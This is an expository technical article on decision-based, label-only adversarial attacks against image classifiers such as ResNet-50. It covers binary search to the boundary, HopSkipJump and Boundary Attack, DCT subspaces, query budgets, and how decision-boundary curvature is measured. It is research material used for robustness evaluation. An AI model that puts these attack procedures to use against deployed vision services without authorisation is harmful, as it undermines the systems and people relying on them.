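# Hard-label attacks that use the geometry of the decision boundary

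## Attacking an image classifier that returns only a label

An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that people see no difference, but that a classifier now labels wrongly. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly labels an image "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a small shift in the pixel values. Methods for making such images are called attacks. They are a security problem for any system that acts on a camera's input. They are also a common way to measure robustness, since the smallest change that makes a model mislabel an image shows how much disturbance the model can tolerate.

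Attacks differ mainly in what the attacker can see. An attacker with access to the whole network can compute its gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each pixel value, and can then shift all the pixels at once in the most damaging direction. An attacker who sees only scores, the probabilities the model assigns to each class, can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the scores change. In the hard-label setting, the classifier returns only a single class name, the hard label, for each image. A submitted image and the label returned for it make up a query. A small change to an ordinary photograph nearly always leaves the label the same, so most queries near the original image teach the attacker nothing.

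Labels change only at the decision boundary, the surface in image space that separates one label from another, so hard-label attacks operate there. *GuidedRay* (2026) sorts these attacks into those that estimate local information about the boundary, those that optimise a search direction, and those that use the boundary's geometric properties to make faster progress. The groups overlap considerably. Several geometric attacks keep an older boundary-following loop and replace one step with a better-informed one.

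Brendel and colleagues, who called this setting "decision-based", studied it mainly because deployed services often reveal only the label and because some defences work only by hiding gradients. They tested the second point on defensive distillation, a training method that leaves a network with almost no usable gradient. A simple gradient attack failed completely on the distilled networks, but their label-only attack still worked. Its mean squared perturbation was about 17% larger than on an ordinary network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 2.3 times as large for small photographs (CIFAR-10). The defence therefore added a little robustness on the photographs, but far less than the gradient attack's failure suggested.

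An attacker who sees only labels needs many queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, noted that Google's vision service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute, and that a service could treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud. Papers in this field therefore compare attacks at a fixed number of queries. This treats all queries as equally bad for the attacker, but *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that they may not be when some returned labels cause the attacker trouble and others do not.

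### The task

Let $x$ be the original image, written as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and let $C(x)$ be its label. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label, $c$. Both goals fit into a function that the attacker can evaluate with one query:

$$\phi(x') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(x') \neq C(x) \text{ (untargeted), or } C(x') = c \text{ (targeted)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

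Images with $\phi = 1$ lie on the adversarial side of the boundary. The attacker wants the nearest of them:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(x') = 1.$$

The attacker tries to minimise the size of the perturbation. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences over all $d$ numbers.

$\phi$ depends on a smoother quantity inside the network. For an untargeted attack, this quantity is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the original class. The boundary is the set of images where this difference equals zero, and the gradient of the difference at a boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker can query only the sign of the difference.

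### Reaching the boundary by binary search

An attacker can easily find an image $\tilde{x}$ that gets the wanted label if it can be far from the original image $x$. An untargeted attack can add enough random noise to $x$, and a targeted attack can use any photograph of the target class. The label changes somewhere on the straight line from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$, and binary search can locate the change.

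Points on the line have the form $x + \alpha(\tilde{x} - x)$, where $\alpha = 0$ gives the original image and $\alpha = 1$ gives the mislabelled one. The attacker queries the midpoint of the interval. If the midpoint is on the adversarial side, it becomes the new upper end; otherwise, it becomes the new lower end. Each query therefore halves the interval. When the interval is shorter than a chosen threshold $\theta$, the search returns its upper end, so the "boundary point" always lies slightly past the boundary, on the adversarial side. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) follows the same convention. If the line crosses the boundary more than once, the search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the one nearest to $x$.

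After $n$ queries the interval is $2^{-n}$ of the starting distance, so reaching a threshold $\theta$ takes $\log_2(1/\theta)$ queries, rounded up. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, stop after 10, which leaves an error of about a thousandth of the starting distance. Chen and colleagues use a far stricter threshold, $\theta = d^{-3/2}$ for the $\ell_2$ norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for the ImageNet photographs on which most of these attacks are compared, has $d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$. Since $\tfrac{3}{2}\log_2 150{,}528 \approx 25.8$, their threshold takes 26 queries to reach.

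The search must stop very close to the boundary because Chen and colleagues then probe around the boundary point with random steps whose length is $1/d$ of the current distance. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random step runs almost entirely along the boundary, and only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length, here 1/388, is perpendicular to it. If the search stopped further from the boundary than this perpendicular distance, nearly every probe would return the same label.

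Whether an attack should spend queries returning to the boundary depends on how it uses the boundary point. In *Triangle Attack*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) added a binary search to each iteration of their method and found that the success rate within 1,000 queries fell as the search grew longer. But Triangle Attack never uses the boundary point, so the search used up queries without helping the attack. An attack that estimates the boundary's direction from labels does need a point on the boundary.

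### The loop: Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack

Many of these attacks start from a misclassified image far from the original and move to the decision boundary. They then repeatedly choose a direction, take a step, and return to the boundary at a point nearer the original. They differ mostly in how they choose the direction.

Boundary Attack, the method Brendel and colleagues introduced, chooses it at random. It keeps a current image $\tilde{x}$ on the adversarial side and repeats the following:

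1. Draw a random perturbation and scale it to a fraction $\delta$ of the current distance from the original.
2. Project the result onto the sphere around the original that passes through $\tilde{x}$, so that the move is sideways and the distance stays the same.
3. Take a small step, a fraction $\epsilon$ of the distance, towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if it is still on the adversarial side, and otherwise discard it.

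The rule for adjusting $\delta$ already uses the boundary's geometry. Near a flat boundary, about half of all small sideways steps should stay on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to be treated as flat, and the attack shortens them. If about half or more do, it lengthens them. The attack adjusts the inward step $\epsilon$ in a similar way, based on how often that step succeeds, and has converged when $\epsilon$ is close to zero.

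Boundary Attack's perturbations are about as small as those from attacks that use the gradient. On ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, its median mean squared perturbation was $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, against $0.75 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for two strong gradient attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. However, it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) attributes this to the search being blind. Chen and colleagues had earlier criticized Boundary Attack more specifically for discarding failed random moves, which also carry information about where the boundary lies.

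HopSkipJumpAttack, HopSkipJump for short, keeps that information. Iteration $t$ goes like this:

1. Binary search along the line to the original gives a boundary point $x_t$.
2. The attack queries $100\sqrt{t}$ random probes around $x_t$ and combines their labels, failures included, into an estimate $v_t$ of the normal vector, the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary that points to the adversarial side.
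3. It steps from $x_t$ along $v_t$ by $\xi_t = \|x_t - x\|_2 / \sqrt{t}$, and halves $\xi_t$ until the new image is on the adversarial side.
4. The next iteration's binary search pulls this image back to the boundary along the line to the original.

Step 3 moves away from the original to get deeper inside the adversarial region. From there, the straight line back to the original meets the boundary at a new point, usually one closer to the original.

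Chen and colleagues proved that, if the boundary is smooth enough, a version of this loop that uses the exact gradient converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. This point may be only a local minimum of the distance to that image. The proof covers step sizes that shrink like $t^{-q}$ with $q$ strictly between 1/2 and 1, so it excludes the $1/\sqrt{t}$ used in practice, where $q$ is exactly 1/2.

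Step 2 uses most of the queries. The first iteration uses 100 queries for probes and about 26 for the binary search, and the share used for probes grows in later iterations. By this arithmetic, 1,000 queries allow about five iterations, and Rahmati and colleagues counted six when they ran the attack. With so few iterations, the progress made in each one matters a great deal. Geometry can increase that progress without additional probes, by choosing a better step from the same normal vector.

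### Searching only among smooth changes

A second way to save queries is to search a smaller space. Guo and colleagues proposed restricting the perturbation to low frequencies, that is, to changes that vary gradually across the picture. They build this low-frequency subspace with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. It rewrites each colour channel $X$ of $n \times n$ pixels as a sum of cosine waves, whose coefficients form the matrix

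$$V = A X A^{\top}, \qquad A_{jk} = a_j \cos\frac{\pi j (2k+1)}{2n},$$

where $j$ and $k$ run from 0 to $n-1$, $a_0 = \sqrt{1/n}$, and $a_j = \sqrt{2/n}$ for every other $j$. Row $j$ of $A$ holds one wave, and a small $j$ means a long one. The entry $V_{pq}$ is the strength of the pattern that follows wave $p$ down the picture and wave $q$ across it. The factors $a_j$ make the transform preserve length, so a perturbation has the same $\ell_2$ size whether one measures it in pixels or in coefficients.

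To draw a smooth random perturbation, the attacker fills the low-frequency corner of $V$ with random numbers, sets everything else to zero and inverts the transform. With a ratio of 1/8, the corner is 28 by 28, which leaves 2,352 numbers out of 150,528 over three channels. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) states the reduction as a divisor, so Guo's 1/8 becomes 8. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) uses a divisor of 4 as its example, which leaves 9,408 numbers. Wang and colleagues keep the lowest 10% of frequencies.

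Guo and colleagues tested whether so small a space contains perturbations that fool the model. They gave a gradient attack full access to the network but confined it to the 2,352 dimensions, and it still fooled the model on every image. The mean squared perturbation rose by a factor of 2.5, which is about 1.6 in distance. At 147 dimensions, the success rate dropped to 56%. The restriction therefore sets a minimum size for the perturbation, but that minimum is low if the subspace is not too small.

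When restricted to low frequencies in the same way, Boundary Attack needed a median of 1,128 queries to reach a fixed perturbation size, down from 4,020. Part of this gain came from using fewer queries per iteration. The ordinary version uses two, one after the sideways move and one after the inward step. Guo and colleagues fixed the sideways step size in the low-frequency version, which let them drop the first query. Counted in iterations, the improvement is a little under twofold. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) attribute the benefit to the low frequencies themselves, not just to having fewer dimensions, and restricting an attack to high frequencies does not reproduce it.

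The subspace also helps less as the number of queries grows. In tests by Rahmati and colleagues, it reduced the median perturbation of their GeoDA attack from 11.76 to 8.16 at 1,000 queries, but only from 1.06 to 1.01 at 20,000.

### Measuring an attack

Three measures recur. The first is the median $\ell_2$ perturbation size over a set of test images after a fixed number of queries. The second is the success rate: the share of images for which the attack gets below a distance threshold within the budget. The third, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is the $\ell_2$ size spread evenly over the $d$ numbers of the image:

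$$\text{RMSE} = \frac{\|x' - x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For a 224 by 224 colour image, $\sqrt{d} \approx 388$, so the $\ell_2$ size is about 388 times the RMSE. Wang and colleagues count successes at RMSE 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. These are $\ell_2$ sizes of about 38.8, 19.4 and 3.9. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the same RMSEs are about 25.5, 12.8 and 2.6 levels. Some papers leave out the square root and report mean squared error. Guo and colleagues set a target of 0.001, which is an RMSE of 0.032 and an $\ell_2$ size of 12.27.

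The factor depends on the size of the image. On CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 numbers, HopSkipJump reached a median $\ell_2$ of 0.56 within 1,000 queries. That is an RMSE of 0.01, the same as for an $\ell_2$ of 3.9 on ImageNet.

A success rate means little without a distance threshold, because these attacks start from a mislabelled image and would always succeed if any distance were allowed. *Back in Black*, by Kaleel Mahmood, Rigel Mahmood and colleagues (2021), separates three conditions that a paper may impose (a wrong label, a query budget and a distance limit) and shows how comparing results obtained under different conditions misleads. Every image these attacks return is mislabelled, so a median distance of 9.75 means a 50% success rate at a threshold of 9.75. The paper's objection that a median distance gives no information about how many images fool the model therefore goes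 too far here. The median does leave out the success rate at other thresholds, and above all the hard images.

The following medians are $\ell_2$ sizes on ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 as the victim.

| Attack and goal | Measured by | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | Chen and colleagues | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | Rahmati and colleagues | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 |
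| HopSkipJump, untargeted | Chen and colleagues | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | Rahmati and colleagues | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | Chen and colleagues | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | Chen and colleagues | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump performs best at every query budget in both papers. However, the same attack on the same type of network does 1.5 to 2.2 times worse in the second paper, which used 350 images where the first used 100, so a median copied from one paper into another's table is weak evidence. Targeted attacks are much harder. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's targeted median is still higher than its untargeted median at 1,000. Chen and colleagues suspect this is partly because starting from an arbitrary photograph of the target class may lead the attack into a poor local minimum.

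### One step in numbers

In a simple example of what HopSkipJump's step achieves, the decision boundary is the horizontal axis of a plane, and the adversarial side is above it. The original image is the point $(4, -3)$, and the attack's current point is $(0, 0)$, on the boundary. The perturbation size is therefore $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$. The boundary point nearest the original is $(4, 0)$, so the smallest possible perturbation size is 3.

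Two dimensions are enough here, even though real images have 150,528 dimensions, because the original image, the boundary point and the normal vector define a plane. Both the step and the move back stay in that plane.

Suppose the attack knows the normal vector exactly. It is $(0, 1)$, straight up. A step of length 1 leads to $(0, 1)$. (HopSkipJump's own rule gives this length at iteration 25, when $5/\sqrt{25} = 1$.) The line from there to the original falls 4 units while it moves 4 to the right, and so it meets the boundary at $(1, 0)$. The new perturbation size is

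$$\sqrt{(4-1)^2 + 3^2} = \sqrt{18} \approx 4.24.$$

The step has removed 0.76 of the 2 units between the starting distance of 5 and the optimum. A second step of length 1 reduces the distance to 3.75, and a third reduces it to 3.44. Each step cuts the remaining sideways offset by a quarter, from 4 to 3, then to 2.25, then to 1.69. On a real classifier, each step also needs a new estimate of the normal vector, which takes a hundred queries or more.

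A longer step would reduce the distance further. For a step of length $s$ the new distance is $\sqrt{(12/(s+3))^2 + 9}$, which is 3.35 for $s = 5$ and approaches 3 as $s$ grows. If the boundary were perfectly flat, the attacker should take a very long step. But real boundaries bend, so a long step along the normal may end outside the adversarial region. The length 1 represents the distance over which the attacker trusts the boundary to stay flat.

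## The curvature of the decision boundary and how it is measured

How long a step the attacker can trust depends on the boundary's curvature, or how fast it bends away from a flat plane. A straight line has a curvature of 0, and a circle of radius $R$ has a curvature of $1/R$. A curve of curvature $\kappa$ departs from its tangent line by about $\tfrac12\kappa u^2$ after a sideways distance $u$. In the example with the original image at $(4,-3)$ and the current point at $(0,0)$, the sideways distance is 4. A boundary with a radius of curvature of 100 would depart from its tangent line by only 0.08, while one with a radius of 10 would depart by 0.8, more than a quarter of the smallest possible perturbation.

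### The boundary between two classes

Let $i$ be the label of the original image and $j$ some other label. Let $f_i$ and $f_j$ be the network's scores for them, before the last step that turns scores into probabilities. The boundary between the two classes is the set of images where the scores are equal:

$$B = \{z : g(z) = 0\}, \qquad g(z) = f_j(z) - f_i(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla g$ points to the side where $j$ wins, so the normal vector is $n = \nabla g / \|\nabla g\|$.

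An untargeted attack faces a boundary made of several such surfaces, one for each neighbouring class. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) point out in *Robustness of classifiers* that this boundary can have very high curvature where the surfaces meet, even when each surface is flat. With linear scores, the region of the original class is an intersection of half-spaces, and an untargeted attack reaches its corners from inside. The region of a target class is also an intersection of half-spaces, but a targeted attack approaches it from outside, so the corners protrude towards the input.

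### Principal curvatures and the shape operator

A surface in $d$ dimensions can bend differently in each of the $d-1$ directions that run along it. To measure the bend in one direction $v$, one slices the boundary with the plane that contains both $v$ and the normal vector. The slice is a curve, and its curvature, known as the normal curvature, is

$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^{\top} H v}{\|\nabla g\|},$$

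where $v$ has length 1 and $H$ is the Hessian of $g$, the matrix of its second derivatives. The formula follows from a short expansion. A move of $u$ along $v$ and $h$ along $n$ changes $g$ by about $\|\nabla g\|\,h + \tfrac12 u^2\, v^{\top} H v$. On the boundary this change must be zero, which gives $h = -\tfrac12\kappa(v)u^2$.

The shape operator holds the bends in all directions at once. It takes a direction along the boundary and returns the rate at which the normal vector turns as one moves that way:

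$$s = \frac{1}{\|\nabla g\|}\, P H P, \qquad P = I - n n^{\top}.$$

The matrix $P$ removes whatever part of a vector lies along the normal. The eigenvectors of $s$ within the boundary are the principal directions $v_1, \dots, v_{d-1}$, all perpendicular to one another, and the eigenvalues are the principal curvatures $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_{d-1}$. They determine the bend in every other direction, since $\kappa(v) = \sum_k \kappa_k (v \cdot v_k)^2$. Their average is the mean curvature:

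$$\bar\kappa = \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\kappa_k.$$

### Which way the boundary bends

The sign of the curvature depends on which side of the boundary the original image is on. Here, curvature is positive where the boundary wraps around the original image and negative where it bulges toward the image. For example, if the original image is inside a ball of radius $R$ and adversarial images fill the space outside, one can take $g(z) = \|z\|^2 - R^2$. Then $H = 2I$ and $\|\nabla g\| = 2R$ on the boundary, so the formula above gives $+1/R$ for every principal curvature. If adversarial images fill the ball and the original image is outside, $g$ becomes $-g$ and every principal curvature is $-1/R$.

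The main papers use the same sign convention for curvature, though some don't make this easy to see. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) draw a positively curved boundary as one that a sideways perturbation crosses early, which means the boundary wraps around the input. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) subtract the current class's score from the target's, as in the definition of $g$ above.

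*Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) uses a drawing to define the sign of the curvature, and reports that the boundary near natural images is biased towards negative curvature. An earlier version, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), includes an algorithm that subtracts the current class's score from the others, so negative curvature means that the boundary bulges toward the input. One table in the earlier version has the opposite signs, with positive averages near natural images. Subtracting the scores in the opposite order would reverse the signs, so the table and the text probably describe the same bulging boundary.

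*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of curvature. It describes positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward towards" the image, which could mean that the boundary curves around the image or bulges towards it. The paper's general formula for the shape operator gives $+1/R$ for an image inside a ball of radius $R$, so positive curvature means that the boundary curves around the image.

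### A limit on curvature at the nearest point

A boundary can wrap around the input only gently at the point nearest to it. Let $D$ be the distance from the original image to its nearest boundary point. A boundary point a small distance $u$ to the side is $\tfrac12\kappa u^2$ closer to the image as measured along the normal, so its squared distance from the image is

$$u^2 + \left(D - \tfrac12\kappa u^2\right)^2 \approx D^2 + (1 - \kappa D)\,u^2.$$

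If $\kappa D$ were greater than 1, the squared distance to the neighbouring point would be less than $D^2$, making that point closer than the nearest one. Hence $\kappa \le 1/D$, which means the radius of curvature must be at least $D$. This limit does not apply to a bulging boundary, where $\kappa$ is negative.

In the numerical example, the nearest boundary point is $(4,0)$, at distance 3. Suppose instead that the boundary is a circle through this point that encloses the original image. If the radius is 4, the centre is $(4,-4)$ and $(4,0)$ is still the nearest point. If the radius is 2, the centre is $(4,-2)$ and $(4,0)$ becomes the farthest point on the circle from the original image, while the nearest is $(4,-4)$, at distance 1.

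Researchers usually measure curvature at the nearest boundary point, where this limit allows bulges of any sharpness but rules out sharp wrapping. Some of the reported bias towards bulging may therefore come from measuring there.

### Mean curvature, curvature in a plane and the loss Hessian

Papers often give curvature as a single number, but that number may be one of several quantities whose values can differ greatly on the same boundary.

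Mean curvature is the average of the signed principal curvatures, so bends in opposite directions can cancel. A saddle with principal curvatures of 2 and −2 has a mean curvature of 0, although it bends both ways. A sharp bend in only one direction also has little effect on the average when there are many directions. If the boundary for a 224 by 224 colour image bends with a radius of 0.01 in one direction and is flat in the other 150,526, its mean curvature is about 0.0007, the same as that of a sphere with a radius of about 1,500.

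An attack that moves within a plane depends on the curve where that plane cuts the boundary. HopSkipJump's plane contains the normal vector, so the curve has curvature $\kappa(v)$, where $v$ is the direction in which the plane runs along the boundary. Other attacks use planes tilted from the normal by an angle $\theta$. The gradient's component in the plane is then $\cos\theta$ times its full length, and the same expansion gives a curvature of $\kappa(v)/\cos\theta$. At 60 degrees, the curve bends twice as sharply as the boundary does in direction $v$.

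The expected value of $\kappa(v)$ for a random direction $v$ along the boundary is the mean curvature. Fawzi and colleagues use this to estimate the mean by averaging $\kappa(v)$ over randomly drawn directions, without computing all the principal curvatures. They evaluate the formula at the image itself instead of at the boundary, which avoids a search for the boundary but assumes that the boundary is near the image. Experiments with random directions therefore mostly measure the mean curvature, and a few strongly curved directions hardly affect the results.

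A third quantity comes from the loss, the number that training reduces, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* uses the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian as a stand-in for boundary curvature. With two classes, the standard cross-entropy loss is $L = \log(1 + e^{g})$, and at a boundary point its Hessian is

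$$H_L = \tfrac12 H + \tfrac14 \nabla g\, \nabla g^{\top}.$$

The first term contains the curvature of the boundary, while the second depends only on how steeply the scores change across it. If $g$ is linear, the boundary is flat and $H = 0$, yet the largest eigenvalue of $H_L$ is $\tfrac14\|\nabla g\|^2$. Doubling all the scores leaves the labels and the boundary unchanged but quadruples this eigenvalue. A large eigenvalue may therefore result from either a sharply curved boundary or just a confident network.

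### Boundaries made of flat pieces

For many networks, the formula for $\kappa(v)$ gives zero almost everywhere. ResNet-50 and many other image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no neuron switches between these two cases, the scores are linear functions of the image, so the boundary is exactly flat.

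The decision boundary bends where a neuron switches on or off. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, use these bends to recover a network's weights from its labels alone. The gradients of $g$ on the two sides of a bend differ by a multiple of the switching neuron's weights, carried back through the earlier layers to the input. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) measures the bend by the angle between the two flat pieces. This angle depends on the slopes of the pieces, not their positions.

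On such a boundary, "low curvature" has to mean that the normal vector turns little over some stated distance. Suppose the boundary bends by 0.01 radians every 0.1 units, always in the same direction. A step of 0.001 usually crosses no bend. Over a distance of 1, the normal turns by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, as it would on a circle of radius 10. If the bends alternate in direction, they partly cancel, and the boundary can look flatter over a long distance than over a short one.

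HopSkipJump's probes are $1/d$ as long as the current distance from the original image, while its step in iteration 4 starts at half that distance. For an ImageNet image, this initial step is about 75,000 times as long as the probes. The probes may all land around a single flat piece of the boundary and let the attack estimate that piece's normal vector very well, but the step can still cross thousands of bends.

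Researchers measuring the curvature of such a network must also choose a scale. According to Paiton and colleagues, Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers used finite differences, which compare gradients a small distance apart. Paiton and colleagues instead trained networks with the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces ReLU's sharp corner with a smooth curve. Their curvature values are therefore well defined, but for slightly different networks than attack papers usually test.

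### The early evidence for a flat boundary

The case for treating the boundary as flat rested mainly on the 2016 and 2018 studies by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and their co-authors. Moosavi-Dezfooli also co-authored GeoDA, one of the attacks that rely on flatness.

The 2016 study compared ordinary adversarial perturbations with perturbations confined to a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. Such a subspace contains only about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the normal vector's length. If the boundary is flat, the smallest successful perturbation within it should therefore be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the distance $D$ to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this stays true up to a constant factor if the boundary bends little enough:

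$$\kappa D \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is close to 1 for large $m$, and $\kappa$ is the largest curvature anywhere on the boundary, regardless of which way the boundary bends. Each boundary point has a largest ball that touches it from inside each of the two regions. The value of $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the radius of the smallest of these balls over all boundary points. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the condition requires a radius of curvature of roughly 500 times the distance to the boundary.

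They then tested the prediction on four networks, with 1,000 images each. On average, the measured perturbations were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted size, even in subspaces with 1% of the dimensions. For the two ImageNet networks, the ratio never exceeded 1.04. From this they inferred that the boundaries have limited curvature.

The prediction clearly works, but it is weaker evidence about curvature than it seems, because the condition on $\kappa$ is sufficient for the result but not necessary. A boundary with sharp bends in a few directions could violate the condition and still give a ratio near 1, since a random subspace contains little of any one direction. Fawzi and colleagues did not estimate $\kappa$, which is hard to do in so many dimensions. They plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundary looked almost straight except at junctions between classes. Each slice contained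 the direction to the nearest boundary point and a random direction, so it was also unlikely to show an isolated bend.

In the 2018 study, Fawzi and colleagues looked for such bends directly by computing the principal curvatures at the nearest boundary point for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on two small networks, LeNet and Network in Network. Most curvatures were close to zero, but a few were strongly positive or negative, and the distribution was skewed toward negative values. The strongly curved directions were largely the same for different images. When the researchers computed these directions from 100 training images, the boundary also curved strongly along them near other images.

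These shared directions matter to an attacker because adversarial perturbations lie largely along them. In the 2017 version, Fawzi and colleagues took the 200 most curved shared directions, out of 3,072 dimensions, and measured what share of a vector's length fell within them. For LeNet, the share was 0.25 for random noise, 0.64 for adversarial perturbations and 0.10 for the difference between two photographs.

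Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a small subspace from directions in which LeNet's boundary wraps around the input. They drew random vectors from it and scaled them to a fifth of the size that ordinary random noise needs to fool most images. Adding the same vector to all unseen images changed the labels of nearly 85% of them. Jetley and colleagues found, on four combinations of network and dataset, that moving images along a strongly wrapping direction pushed them into the target class, while moving them along flat directions had little effect on the scores.

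A network's architecture alone does not guarantee a flat decision boundary. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), by Ben Poole and colleagues, showed that the boundary's curvature can grow exponentially with the number of layers in networks with random weights.

### Curvature in random and adversarial subspaces

Paiton and colleagues compared the boundary's curvature in random directions with its curvature in the directions an attacker would want. They used ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10. One copy of each had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples, here with a perturbation size of 0.5, to the training images.

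For each of 100 correctly classified test images, ten per class, they built an adversarial subspace. An optimiser with full access to the network first searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It then repeatedly searched for the smallest one perpendicular to all those already found, up to 50 directions. The search is greedy and approximate, so the distances it gives are upper bounds.

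The boundary was close in many directions. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95% of test images correctly, but a perturbation of size 0.25 reduced this to 2% along the first direction and 10% along the tenth. The researchers also sampled 100 random directions within each subspace and found that the distance to the boundary generally changed smoothly between the axes. They left out samples whose boundary point had impossible pixel values, which were up to 60% of the samples for the ordinary network, so they showed this smoothness only for the part of the subspace that contains valid images.

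They measured curvature for 50 of the images, with ten adversarial directions each. To restrict it to a subspace, they used $Q s Q^{\top}$, where the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The eigenvalues of this smaller matrix are the principal curvatures that someone confined to the subspace would meet. The paper plots the values instead of listing them, but the comparisons are clear:

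- Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures.
- Curvature was notably larger in adversarial subspaces than in random ones.
- The ordinary network's boundary tended to bulge toward the input, both in the full space and in adversarial subspaces.
- Mean curvature was higher at boundary points between an image and its adversarial version than at points between two test images.

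A smaller check on WideResNet-70-16, with ten images and eight directions per image, gave largely the same results. Experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST) did too, although curvature was generally lower there.

Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier papers computed curvature incorrectly. They tested several formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be $1/r$. For a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the formula of Poole and colleagues had an average error of 0.1. But one extra zero among ten eigenvalues would produce exactly this error. The formula is the same as the one for $s$ above, which always gives a zero eigenvalue along the normal. Discarding that zero leaves nine correct eigenvalues.

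A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis did much worse, with an average error of about 150 on the same sphere. It builds the projection $P$ from the gradient without first scaling the gradient to length 1. The 2018 study contains the same expression. If its code also left out the scaling, its curvature values are unreliable. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier calculations may have been correct in practice, and their measurements agree with the main findings that the boundary bends strongly in a few directions and tends to bulge toward the input.

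Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images. The difference was large in adversarial subspaces and smaller in random ones, so tests along random directions would miss much of it. Adversarial training affected curvature much more than the choice of architecture did.

Adversarial training also moved the boundary further away. Along the first direction, a perturbation of size 0.5 reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to zero but the adversarially trained one's only from 91% to 65%. This greater distance offsets some of what an attacker gains from the lower curvature. A step of length $aD$ along the boundary deviates from the tangent plane by $\tfrac12 a^2 \kappa D$ as a fraction of the distance $D$, so for a given $a$ the relative error is proportional to $\kappa D$. If adversarial training makes the distance five times as large, the curvature has to fall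 to less than a fifth of its original value before the boundary is flatter relative to the attacker's steps. Paiton and colleagues report distance and curvature separately, not their product.

### How far an attacker can rely on flatness

The evidence for a flat approximation is strongest along random directions. It comes from the subspace experiments, the plotted slices and Paiton and colleagues' random subspaces, on networks from LeNet to VGG-19. An attack that explores at random should therefore encounter a nearly flat boundary over distances comparable to the distance from the image to the boundary.

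The approximation is probably also good early in a targeted attack that starts from another photograph. The line between two photographs lies mostly outside the strongly curved directions, and mean curvature is lower at boundary points between two test images. The finding about mean curvature is weaker evidence because curvatures of opposite sign may cancel when averaged.

Treating the boundary as flat is least safe near the end of a successful attack. By then the perturbation is small, and small adversarial perturbations lie largely in directions in which the boundary curves. The boundary there tends to bulge toward the input, with no limit on how sharply. Where it curves around the input instead, its radius of curvature is guaranteed to be at least the distance from the input to the boundary, but only at the boundary point nearest the input.

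The measurements also cover a narrow range of models. The full sets of principal curvatures come from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, whose images have at most 3,072 pixel values. Most attack papers report their results on ImageNet networks, for which the evidence consists of plotted slices, the subspace experiment and estimates of average curvature.

An attacker who sees only labels can check flatness to some extent. Boundary Attack does this by counting how many random sideways steps stay on the adversarial side, which should be about half if the boundary is flat. A random step of length $\delta$ typically moves about $\delta/\sqrt{d}$ along the normal, while the boundary shifts by about $\tfrac12\bar\kappa\delta^2$. The two are equal at $\delta = 2/(\bar\kappa\sqrt{d})$, which is about 7 for an ImageNet image and a mean curvature of 0.0007. For much shorter steps, the fraction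 stays near one half. Because the test depends on the mean curvature, a saddle that bends strongly in both directions can pass it as easily as a plane.

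## The boundary's normal vector, estimated from labels

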